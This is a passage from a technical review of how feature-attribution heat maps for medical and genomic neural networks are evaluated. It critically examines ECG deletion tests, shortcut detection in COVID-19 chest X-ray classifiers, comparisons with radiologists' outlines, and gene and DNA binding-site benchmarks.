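Grad-CAM did worst in Arends and colleagues' deletion test but best in an earlier one by Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), described in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*. They trained networks to detect premature heartbeats in eight-second, single-lead ECGs. They then replaced short stretches of the trace with their average value, once starting with the highest attributions and once with the lowest. The score is the area between the two resulting curves, which is large if the top-ranked stretches matter much more than the bottom-ranked ones.

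Grad-CAM and integrated gradients both scored 0.89, DeepSHAP scored 0.88, and random attributions scored close to zero. This is good evidence that integrated gradients and DeepSHAP found parts of the trace that the networks relied on. KernelSHAP scored only 0.24, perhaps because each ECG has 2,049 data points and the program can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the coalitions.

The two studies probably got different results for Grad-CAM because their tasks differ. An eight-second trace contains several heartbeats, so a coarse map can do well by highlighting the abnormal one. In Arends and colleagues' study, the whole input was one averaged beat, and the map had to highlight the right part of it. A method's result on one ECG task may therefore be a poor predictor of its result on another.

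### A more favourable study

In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion about heat maps. They trained a network to sort single heartbeats into five classes, using a public database of recordings from 47 people, and reported 98.51% accuracy. They used Grad-CAM and integrated gradients to explain the network.

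Deleting the top 20% of features lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random deletion. Inserting only the top 30% into an empty input restored 91.3% of the network's original confidence. After the weights were randomised, the maps had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the originals. The researchers concluded that the explanations are reliable and match the way cardiologists read ECGs.

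The two 2026 studies differ less in their results than in their conclusions. In both, maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights, and predictions got worse when they deleted the highlighted points. Fatima and colleagues compared their maps with random ones, a fairly easy standard to meet. Arends and colleagues also compared maps between methods and between retrained networks, and much of their evidence of unreliability came from these comparisons. Fatima and colleagues do not report either comparison.

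The studies also used different measures, so the sizes of their drops cannot be compared. One measured the network's confidence. If a network is 99% confident in a diagnosis, a 42.6% drop leaves it 57% confident, and it would still choose the same diagnosis. The other measured AUROC, which depends on how the network ranks patients, not on its confidence.

Fatima and colleagues also report the 42.6% without separating their two explanation methods, so it is not a result for integrated gradients alone. They do not state how they filled the gaps left by the deletions. If their maps marked continuous stretches such as the QRS complex while the random deletions were scattered, some of the difference could come from the shape of the gaps, as it did with Song and colleagues' rectangles.

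The match with cardiologists' reading is weaker than it seems. On average, the QRS complex received 61.4% of the attribution, the P wave 19.7%, the T wave 14.2% and the rest of the trace 4.7%. The researchers measured a P wave as taking up 19% to 23% of the window, so it received about as much attribution as it would if the attribution were spread evenly. The window ends about 260 milliseconds after the peak of the QRS complex, before a typical T wave ends, which may have reduced the T wave's share.

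These shares add up to 100%, but the network also receives four numbers that describe the time between beats. The explanation therefore assigns no share to the timing of beats, even though an early beat is one of the main signs of some arrhythmias the network must recognise.

Errors in the paper are a further reason for caution. It reports a score of 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.72, which is impossible. It describes the test set as half of the recordings in one place and about a tenth of the patients in another, and its discussion contains a leftover drafting remark. The paper's results deserve less weight than those of Arends and colleagues, who tested far more networks and patients.

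### Whether the maps help doctors

In *From signal to bedside*, a reply to Arends and colleagues, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) accept the findings but argue that technical tests are not enough. They also point out that the data came from one hospital, all the networks had the same basic design, and the researchers tuned the explanation methods by trial and error. Other designs, such as transformers, might give different results.

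Their main concern is that nobody has established how heat maps affect doctors' decisions. In a usability study that both groups cite, clinicians gave the helpfulness of ECG maps an average rating of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose randomised studies in which some doctors see only the network's prediction and others also see a map. Researchers would measure the doctors' accuracy, whether their confidence matches it, and how often they override the network's mistakes.

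Such a study would not replace tests of faithfulness. A map could make a doctor more accurate by highlighting an abnormal wave that the network had ignored, even though the map would be wrong about the network. A map could also make a doctor more likely to accept a network's misdiagnosis by highlighting a medically sensible part of the ECG. A deletion test would not detect that effect, because it doesn't involve doctors.

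## Editing chest X-rays to check what a model relies on

In a deletion test, a researcher removes whatever the heat map highlights, even if nobody knows what it is. If the map highlights something recognisable, such as the letter that marks the left side of a chest X-ray, the researcher can edit only that and see how the prediction changes. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used such edits to investigate why networks that detect COVID-19 failed at new hospitals. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

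### A separate source for each diagnosis

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained networks on X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical network of this kind and trained it separately on two data sets.

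| | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 X-rays from 262 patients, collected from publications and websites | 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at one US hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596 X-rays from 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 X-rays from 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia |

The X-rays without COVID-19 did not all come from healthy people, and the network also learned to recognise 14 other findings in them.

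The network trained on Dataset I did well on unseen images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on Dataset II. The network trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I, although both of Dataset II's sources were in the same region.

Such a drop could also have causes other than shortcuts. Published X-rays may tend to show clear cases of COVID-19, whereas the labels in Dataset II came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive there may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and it also remained when they used simpler networks.

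Accuracy alone may not show why a network fails on data from elsewhere. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published types of network on 20,515 X-rays from 25 UK hospital centres. The networks did about as well as radiologists on UK patients but poorly on a Spanish data set. Of the 426 positive X-rays in that set, 76 showed no visible COVID-19 and 100 showed only mild disease, so harder cases may explain part of the drop. The networks may also have learned a shortcut, because every X-ray from before 2019 counted as negative and older images may look different.

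### What the maps highlighted

DeGrave and colleagues looked for specific shortcuts by computing heat maps with expected gradients. They used training images without COVID-19 as the background, so each map shows what made an X-ray's prediction differ from the predictions for those images. For several X-rays, they also tried a background from the other data set and got similar maps.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, where COVID-19 causes visible changes. Many also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, or arrows added for publication. Others highlighted the image edges, the shoulders, the diaphragm or the heart's outline. In one X-ray of a patient with COVID-19, the bottom corners had the largest attributions. Radiologists don't routinely use the edges, the diaphragm or the heart's outline to look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues thought these areas probably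 reflected how the patients were positioned and whether the X-rays passed through them from front to back or from back to front.

A news article by the university's Allen School (2021) states that the models ignored clinically significant signs of the disease. That claim goes further than the evidence supports, since some maps did highlight the lungs.

### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and ran the network again. In a separate edit, they took an X-ray without COVID-19 and moved the shoulders and collarbones up into the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images.

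They measured the effect in log odds. If the network gives COVID-19 a probability of $p$, the log odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The log odds are 0 for a probability of 50%, negative below that and positive above it. For example, a probability of 1% has log odds of −4.60. Adding 6.57 gives log odds of 1.97, or a probability of 88%.

Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb the network, so the researchers also made 1,000 random edits with patches of the same size. They then calculated an empirical p-value,

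$$p_{\text{emp}} = \frac{r+1}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of random edits and $r$ is the number that changed the output further in the same direction than the real edit did. The added 1 counts the real edit as well, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/1001, or about 0.001. The last column of the table follows from the published p-values, which are 0.001 for the first edit and 0.005 for the other two.

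| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image move to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

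These are large effects for details unrelated to the lungs. Swapping the markers was a better test than erasing them, because both images still had a marker afterwards. The network must have responded to a difference between the markers, not just to the presence of one.

Four random edits raised the output for the negative image more than the new marker did. Those patches may have contained another shortcut or part of the marker. The change in log odds alone doesn't show whether the diagnosis changed, since an increase of 13.85 would raise a probability of one in a million to only about 51%.

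The p-values compare edits within one image. They show that the marker mattered more than almost any other patch of that size, but not how many other X-rays this would hold for. *ExSum* (2022) makes this point with a watermark in COVID-19 X-rays. When people say that a model relies on a watermark, they mean that it is likely to do so in any image that has one. Researchers could test this by swapping the markers throughout the test set and measuring the change in accuracy.

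### How much the maps contributed

Nobody could try every possible edit, so DeGrave and colleagues used the maps to get ideas about what the network might be using, then tested those ideas with edits. The edits are convincing even if one doubts expected gradients, because they changed the network's output whether or not the maps were faithful. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test in view of their impossibility theorem.

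Even without a heat map, an attentive researcher might have thought to test the markers. An earlier study had found that networks could use text on X-rays to detect pneumonia. DeGrave and colleagues also averaged all the X-rays from each source, and the average images visibly differed in their markers and borders.

The main experiments edited only the markers and the shoulders. The maps suggested that the network also relied on the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, but these experiments did not test that. The researchers would have had no reason to edit a shortcut that the maps missed, so successful edits cannot show that the list of shortcuts is complete.

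### What the guarantee for these methods covers

DeGrave and colleagues prefer expected and integrated gradients partly because these methods are "provably guaranteed" to credit important pixels and never to credit unimportant ones. The mathematical properties behind this claim guarantee much less. A pixel is certain to get zero credit only if changing it could never change the output, whatever the rest of the image looked like. In a typical image network, almost every pixel can affect the output for some image, so the guarantee covers very few pixels.

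A small example shows how a pixel can get credit without mattering in any real image. Let $m$ be 1 if a marker is present and 0 if it is absent, let $c$ be 1 if a corner is bright and 0 if it is dark, and let the network's output be

$$f = m + 4m(1-m)\,c.$$

In a real X-ray, the marker is either there or not, so $m(1-m)$ is zero and brightening the corner has no effect. But integrated gradients also uses blends of the X-ray and the baseline, in which the marker is partly visible and the corner does affect the output. With a baseline that has neither feature and an X-ray that has both, the corner gets an attribution of 2/3 and the marker 1/3. The exact Shapley values are 0 for the corner and 1 for the marker, because they use only images in which each feature is completely present or absent. The example is artificial, but integrated gradients also gives real networks blended images that are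 unlike anything in their training data.

The guarantee that important pixels receive nonzero attribution also applies only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs. Two X-rays usually differ in thousands of pixels. In the earlier protein example, integrated gradients gave protein A zero attribution, although the output depended on it. With expected gradients, a pixel's positive and negative attributions for different background images can also cancel.

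### Turning a negative X-ray into a positive one

DeGrave and colleagues also looked for shortcuts without using attributions. They trained a CycleGAN, a set of networks that alters images. One network turned X-rays without COVID-19 into X-rays that looked as if they came from the COVID-19 source, and another did the reverse. Two more networks learned to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which pushed the first two to make more convincing alterations. Converting an image and then converting it back also had to restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

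The CycleGAN made the lungs more opaque to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, so the images contained real signs of disease that a network could learn. It also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and it changed the brightness of the image borders. These edits supported what the maps had shown. They also made some differences easier to understand, because a viewer can see what changed in the picture and not only where to look, as with a heat map.

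A CycleGAN learns how two groups of images differ, but not which of those differences the diagnostic network uses. DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the altered images to the diagnostic networks. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that this typically made the networks predict the opposite class, so the altered features were enough to change the diagnosis. But the CycleGAN changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed. Editing one marker at a time is a better way to find that out.

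Generated images can also help find shortcuts in the data. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a radiologist examined synthetic X-rays from a model called DiffChest for features related to the patient's treatment or body that could act as shortcuts. Many of the real X-rays had the same features. Checking the real images matters because an image generator could invent or exaggerate a feature.

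### Shortcuts that work at other hospitals

A network could rely on a shortcut and still do well at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they had not been trained on. For example, if more men than women had COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network could gain accuracy by recognising men. Differences in patient positioning also appeared in both data sets.

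From this and the loss of half the performance, they concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure it directly. Being able to recognise sex doesn't mean the COVID-19 network used it, and the lost half may include real signs of disease that look different on another hospital's equipment.

### Planting shortcuts to see whether SHAP finds them

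Researchers can measure how often maps miss a shortcut by adding one to the training images. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to some of the positive training images, varying the proportion from 0% to 100%.

They counted only test images for which adding the shortcut changed the diagnosis, so they knew the network was using it. The score is the share of the shortcut's pixels with attributions in the top 10% for the image. If a tag covers 200 pixels and 150 of them are in the top 10%, the map scores 0.75. A random map would score about 0.10.

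SHAP did best of the five methods applied to the trained network. The SHAP routine used here groups neighbouring pixels into blocks. It was extremely good at finding the hospital tags but much worse at finding the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one block while a long, thin line crosses many. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did poorly. Guided Backpropagation gave the tag area a similar score whether or not the network relied on the shortcut.

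This is good evidence that SHAP can reveal a small, compact shortcut like the side markers, but Sun and colleagues did not test expected or integrated gradients. They also knew where each shortcut was, while a doctor examining an unfamiliar network would have to notice the highlighted area and recognise it as a problem. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues that found four gradient-based methods ineffective at revealing shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees.

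### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Many researchers instead check whether a map highlights the disease. In an example from *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection* (2024), SHAP and LIME both failed to highlight a large mass in a chest X-ray and marked areas outside the lungs, and their maps differed. The researchers presented this as a failure of the explanations, to show the advantage of their own method. But if the network had relied on something outside the lungs, a map that highlighted the mass would have been wrong.

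*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about a well-known comparison by Saporta and colleagues (2022). Saporta and colleagues compared maps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding. All seven generally located the findings less accurately than a separate group of radiologists did.

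Baniecki and colleagues trained a network on the same collection of X-rays. They then retrained it in two ways, one rewarding Grad-CAM maps that fell inside the outlines and the other rewarding maps that fell outside them. The hit rate in the table is the share of images whose most strongly highlighted point lies inside the outline.

| Network | Collapsed lung tissue: AUROC | Collapsed lung tissue: hit rate | Widened area around the heart: AUROC | Widened area around the heart: hit rate |
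|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Rewarded for maps inside the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Rewarded for maps outside the outline | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The same explanation method could therefore look excellent or useless, depending on the network. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that comparing maps with outlines mainly tests the network. But the experiment doesn't show that the retrained networks relied on different parts of the image. Retraining may have changed the maps more than how the networks made their predictions, which would be a weakness of Grad-CAM.

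The effect was also smaller for integrated gradients. In further experiments with three types of network, Baniecki and colleagues measured the share of the top-ranked pixels inside the outlines. For integrated gradients, this share differed by only 0.01 to 0.18 between networks rewarded for maps inside the outlines and those rewarded for maps outside them.

A map that misses the disease may still be faithful to what the network uses. If a network recognises a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map will highlight the tube. As with the artificial lesions in brain scans, a network may also need only part of a lesion, or it may use healthy tissue for comparison. A map that covers the lesion perfectly may be plausible but unfaithful, and one would have to edit the lesion to find out whether the network uses it.

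The choice of measure also affects how closely maps appear to agree with radiologists. *Is our attention misplaced?* reports that maps agreed with radiologists' annotations on 88% to 97% of pixels in chest X-rays and mammograms. Every pixel that both the map and the radiologist left unmarked counted as agreement, so if a lesion covered 5% of an image, a blank map would score 95%. The paper used occlusion, which covers one part of an image at a time, for one network and attention maps for another, so the result does not concern Shapley-type methods.

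### Medical-image benchmarks from 2026

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, tested integrated gradients on VinDr-CXR, a public set of chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. They used boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on, computed 1,528 maps for three types of network, and used LIME as an additional check.

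Even when the diagnosis was correct, the average share of attribution inside the boxes was at most 15.3% for any network. Whether that is low depends on how much of the image the boxes covered. If they covered 5% of the image, a share of 15.3% would be about three times what would be expected by chance.

Even when a network predicted the wrong condition, its maps concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict. One network's maps also highlighted the abnormality in 51.4% of the cases it had missed, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. A doctor who sees a real abnormality highlighted could easily take this as support for the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

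Zain and colleagues also ran a weight randomisation test. After randomisation, the maps for a DenseNet-121, the type of network that DeGrave and colleagues mainly used, still had a correlation of 0.51 with the originals, which they consider a marginal failure. The other two networks had correlations of 0.26 and −0.16. DenseNets pass signals directly from early layers to later ones, so part of the similarity may be legitimate, as with the skip connections in the ECG networks. The result is a reason to check DenseNet maps by editing the X-rays, but it does not weaken the marker and shoulder experiments, which measured the network's output directly.

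In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 explanation methods on ten medical image sets, including CT scans, retinal images, microscope images, skin photographs and ultrasound. They left out the two chest X-ray sets because of problems such as very uneven class sizes. Six of the methods were integrated gradients or variants of it. The others were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and occlusion. They did not test SHAP, DeepLIFT or expected gradients.

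For each of three types of network, Kowsar and colleagues ranked the 11 methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. Ordinary integrated gradients had average ranks from 4.08 to 8.67, depending on the network and the type of image, where 6 is the middle rank. The best method overall was SmoothGrad for one network, Grad-CAM for another and occlusion for the third.

An average over such different measures is hard to interpret. Three of them track how the prediction changes when researchers remove pixels, restore them or add noise, and the results depend partly on how the researchers alter the image. Another measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. A map that never changed would get a perfect score on it, even if the map were unrelated to the network. The benchmark is good evidence against choosing one method for every network, but it does not show which method would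 find a misleading marker.

For brain scans, *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) compared seven such measures with clinical evidence, including radiologists' assessments and known links between a condition and the size of brain regions. Many common measures barely correlated with this evidence. The only one that did consistently well was stability when the researchers retrained the network from a different random start. Retraining is therefore a useful test, but it would not expose a shortcut that every retrained network learns, which could easily happen with the COVID-19 side markers.

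## Comparing explanations with known biology

Molecular biologists can compare an explanation with catalogues of which genes are active in which tissues and where proteins bind to DNA, which serve the same purpose as the radiologists' outlines. This is a stricter test than judging a heat map by eye, because a researcher can count the matches. But the count means little unless the researcher also knows how many matches an explanation unrelated to the network would produce. For example, if a catalogue lists nearly half of all genes, then on average nearly half of the genes in a random selection will match.

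Even a carefully counted match with known biology is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. *Beyond Local Inspection* makes this point about its own comparison of ECG maps with diagnostic guidelines.

### Genes that tell tissues apart

Yap, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying explainability of a deep learning tissue classifier trained on RNA-seq data*, set out to test whether SHAP is reliable for networks with thousands of inputs. They used 16,651 samples from GTEx, a public collection of gene activity measurements from human tissues without disease. Each sample gives the activity of 18,884 genes and comes from one of 47 types of tissue. They held back 50 samples of each type and trained a convolutional network on the rest. It recognised the tissues very well, with an average F1 score of 96.1%. (The F1 score is high only if the network finds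 most samples of a tissue and is usually right when it names that tissue.)

They explained the predictions with expected gradients, using the training samples as background. For each tissue, they ranked the genes by median attribution in correctly classified samples and kept the top 103. This gave 4,841 picks but only 2,423 different genes, because many genes were picked for several tissues.

Yap and colleagues compared the top SHAP genes with those found by edgeR, a standard program for finding differentially expressed genes, which are more or less active in one group of samples than in another. They listed a gene for a tissue if its activity there was more than 16 times higher or lower than in the other tissues and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 2,423 top SHAP genes, 98.6% were on the edgeR list for at least one tissue. Yap and colleagues concluded that SHAP is reliable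 for explaining networks of this kind.

The 98.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because the combined edgeR list contained 7,854 genes, or 42% of the total. We would expect about 1,008 matches from 2,423 genes picked at random. The comparison is also lenient, because a gene that SHAP picked for the liver counts as a match even if its activity is unusual only in the testis.

Yap and colleagues also report a stricter count, which includes a gene only if it is on the edgeR list for the same tissue. The percentage is lower, but it is much better evidence because the single-tissue lists are far shorter. The last column of the table is calculated from their published totals.

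| Comparison | Matches | Expected for random genes |
|---|---|---|
| Top genes on the combined edgeR list | 2,389 of 2,423 (98.6%) | 1,008 (42%) |
| Picks on the edgeR list for the same tissue | 3,499 of 4,841 (72%) | 167 (3.4%) |
| Top genes shared with a second data set, per tissue | 41 of 103 (median) | 0.6 |

In the strict comparison, the match was about 21 times as good as chance, compared with 2.4 times in the lenient one. It ranged from 100% for the testis to less than 25% for the junction between the oesophagus and the stomach. The network also had its lowest recognition rate for the junction, at 58% of samples. Most of the 1,342 picks that failed the strict comparison did differ significantly between tissues, but by less than a factor of 16. Yap and colleagues suggest that the network may pick up subtler patterns than edgeR does. That is possible, but with thousands of samples even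 a trivial difference in activity can be statistically significant.

The second data set provides some of the best evidence in the study. It consists of 126 samples from 21 tissues, collected by a different project, the Human Protein Atlas. The network classified all but five correctly. Those five were fat tissue that it classified as breast, which contains a lot of fat, and two of them did come from the breast. When Yap and colleagues computed attributions for the new samples, a median of 41 of the top 103 genes for each tissue were the same as before (range 20 to 63), while chance would give less than one. So the rankings don't just reflect how one project collected and processed its samples. However, both sets of attributions came from the same trained network. A retrained network might rank the genes differently, as happened in Claborne and colleagues' experiments with infected lung cells.

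### How much of the match is built in

Even a match far above chance could be weak evidence about the network. Expected gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the sample and the background. Yap and colleagues gave the network gene activity on a logarithmic scale, on which a gene 16 times as active as in the background differs by 4, and a gene twice as active differs by 1. With equal gradients, the first gene gets four times the attribution of the second. edgeR also lists genes with large differences in activity, so even a network with random weights would probably produce a ranking that matches the list much better than chance.

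This multiplication is appropriate, because a gene that doesn't differ from the background can't account for a difference in the prediction and should get no credit. But it also makes random genes too easy a comparison. Yap and colleagues could have randomised the network's weights and counted the matches again, or ranked the genes by their difference in activity without using the network.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of the second kind in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*. They explained large pretrained models that recognise a single cell's type from its gene activity. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network much as DeepLIFT does, but it does not compute Shapley values. They checked how high each ranking placed the marker genes, which biologists use to recognise cell types.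 Rankings by attribution did far better than rankings by activity alone, for both blood and brain cells. When the models distinguished 22 subtypes of blood cell, the marker genes also ranked higher in correctly classified cells than in misclassified ones. This is better evidence that the explanations reflect something the models learned, because high activity alone could not have produced it.

They also measured how much two marker genes shared by closely related blood cells contributed without any interaction with other genes. The contribution was close to zero in all four pairs of subtypes they examined. The markers were informative mainly in combination with the cell's other genes, much as lactate counted for more when the model also had the patient's age. Two models could therefore rank the same markers highly but use them in quite different ways, which a list of markers would not show.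 Rezaei Jafari and colleagues warn that conclusions from comparisons with known biology depend strongly on the choice of biological reference, baseline and null model (the model of what chance would produce).

For networks that predict plant traits from gene activity, *GRAFT* (2026) instead reports the probability that random genes would overlap with a list of differentially expressed genes at least as much as the top 1,024 SHAP genes did. For one type of network, this probability ranged from about 4 in a million to less than 1 in $10^{28}$, depending on the trait. For another type given the same input, the overlap was close to chance. The biology and the explanation method were the same, so the difference must come from the networks or from how well the method works on each. A tiny probability doesn't imply a large overlap. Yap and colleagues' lists are so long that the probability would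 be tiny for both of their comparisons with edgeR, so the ratio of the actual overlap to that expected by chance is more useful there.

### Clustering with random genes

In their other main test, Yap and colleagues checked whether their 2,423 genes could separate the tissues without the network. Using only those genes, they reduced each sample to a point on a map and used a program to sort the points into 47 clusters. They scored the result from 0 to 1. The score is high if each cluster contains a single tissue and each tissue falls into a single cluster.

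| Genes used | Score |
|---|---|
| 2,423 top SHAP genes | 0.850 |
| 7,854 edgeR genes | 0.842 |
| All 18,884 genes | 0.836 |
| Ten random sets of 2,423 genes | 0.824 to 0.834 |

The SHAP genes performed best, but a random eighth of the genes did almost as well. Yap and colleagues also compared the SHAP genes with 100 random sets and calculated that a random set had less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing as well. The advantage is probably real, but it is only about 0.02. The researchers acknowledge that tissues differ in so many genes that almost any large selection is enough to tell them apart.

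Cancer researchers had already run into this problem. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compared 47 published gene lists with random lists of the same size. Most of the published lists predicted patients' survival, and researchers had often taken this as a sign that the genes were biologically relevant. But 11 of the 47 did worse than the median random list, and only 18 did better than at least 95% of random lists. Yap and colleagues' genes would easily pass this comparison with random lists.

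But the clustering test doesn't involve the network, so it can't show whether the network used these genes. Yap and colleagues could have tested this by replacing the activity of the 2,423 genes with average values, running the trained network again, and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from replacing 2,423 other genes that differ about as much between tissues. They ran no such experiment. Their study gives good evidence that expected gradients picks out genes that distinguish tissues, and that it picks many of the same ones in new samples, but much weaker evidence that these are the genes the network relies on.

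### Five methods and five proteins

Lists of binding sites allow a more precise test than lists of genes, because an explanation has to highlight the right few letters in a sequence of several hundred. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 genomics papers and found that few tested their explanations systematically. They then ran a binding-site test of their own. For each of five DNA-binding proteins, they trained three large DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) to tell sequences that the protein binds from sequences that it doesn't. They explained the predictions with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, LIME, in silico mutagenesis, and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how much changes at one position affect a model's predictions at others.

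The proteins were chosen to be easy or hard in different ways. CTCF and MAX were meant to be easy because they have long, clear motifs. GATA1 was meant to test precision because its motif is short. SP1 and TBP were meant to show whether the methods confuse a motif with the general composition of the DNA, because SP1 binds to sequences rich in G and C, and TBP binds to the TATA box, which is rich in T and A.

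The five methods often disagreed. The rank correlation between the maps of any two methods was below 0.4 on average, and for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian it was slightly negative. But these correlations cover every letter in a sequence, and most letters probably have little effect, so much of the disagreement may be about how to rank unimportant letters.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the 20 highest-ranked positions. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.494. A typical pair of maps may well have shared about 13 of the 20 positions, since two lists of 20 that share 13 have a Jaccard similarity of 13/27, or 0.48. The researchers misread the measure when they describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. The similarity is far above the roughly 0.02 expected by chance, although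 related methods tend to agree anyway.

One of the models, DNABERT-2, classified only 58.7% of the MAX sequences correctly, which is not much better than chance. Even a faithful explanation of that model would probably not have looked much like the MAX motif.

To measure agreement with biology, the researchers found the stretch of DNA letters, equal in length to the known binding site, that had the highest total attribution. They then calculated what share of the site it covered. With Nucleotide Transformer, the median share was above 0.5 for CTCF and between 0.2 and 0.4 for GATA1 and MAX. For SP1 and TBP, it was close to zero with all five methods. Zhou and colleagues interpreted this as a failure of the explanations and thought the DNA's general composition had confounded them.

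The known sites came from the UniBind database. They are predictions with experimental support, although the researchers call them experimentally validated. Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues (2021) explain in *UniBind* that the underlying experiments find regions of a few hundred letters in which a protein is attached to the DNA, directly or through another protein. A program then looks for a stretch that resembles the protein's known motif and lies close to the region's peak, where the experimental signal is strongest. An explanation that highlights a real but unusual binding site would therefore count as wrong. This selection also places most of the listed sites near the middle of the sequence, which matters when calculating how many matches to expect by chance.

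### What chance would give

Han and Kim (2026) replied to the audit in September with *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*. They object that a raw overlap is hard to interpret because an explanation that ignores the sequence would also overlap the site sometimes, and how often depends on the protein.

For a site of $L$ letters in a sequence of $N$ letters, they give the average overlap by chance as

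$$\pi_0 = \frac{L}{N-L+1}.$$

The CTCF site is 19 letters long, in a sequence of 512 letters. A 19-letter stretch can start at 494 positions. It covers the whole site at one position, 18/19 of it when shifted by one letter in either direction, 17/19 when shifted by two, and so on. These shares add up to 19, so a randomly placed stretch covers 19/494 of the site on average, or 0.0385. For MAX, whose site has 10 letters, the average is 0.0199. The same raw score therefore means less for CTCF than for MAX. Across 268 proteins, this chance level ranged from 0.0118 to 0.0427.

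An explanation that always highlighted the middle of the sequence would do better than this, because most sites are there. Han and Kim therefore also calculated a chance level from the actual positions of the sites, which is 0.0697 for CTCF. They corrected each score $s$ with the formula

$$\frac{s-\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the chance level. The result is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. They trained their own versions of HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 and explained them with integrated gradients.

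| Protein | Length of site | Chance, any position | Chance, actual positions | Raw recovery | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.0385 | 0.0697 | 0.586 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.0219 | 0.0443 | 0.502 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 10 | 0.0199 | 0.0364 | 0.339 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 15 | 0.0301 | 0.0531 | 0.013 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.0301 | 0.0478 | 0.009 | −0.041 |

GATA1, which Zhou and colleagues had included as a hard case, came second. Han and Kim note that its listed sites are 11 letters long, not the roughly six the audit mentions, so they are not especially short. TBP and SP1 were no better than chance. Han and Kim do not interpret the negative signs because the values are so close to zero.

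They attribute this to the correction, but the table shows that the correction lowered every score by 0.06 or less and that GATA1 ranked second before the correction too. Zhou and colleagues had also reported similar scores for GATA1 and MAX, so the two groups' findings differ less than the reply suggests. The correction matters most for low scores. CTCF's raw score of 0.05, for example, is below the chance level for the actual positions, though it might look like weak recovery. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with a random baseline in their own guidelines but, as Han and Kim note, did not do so for these scores.

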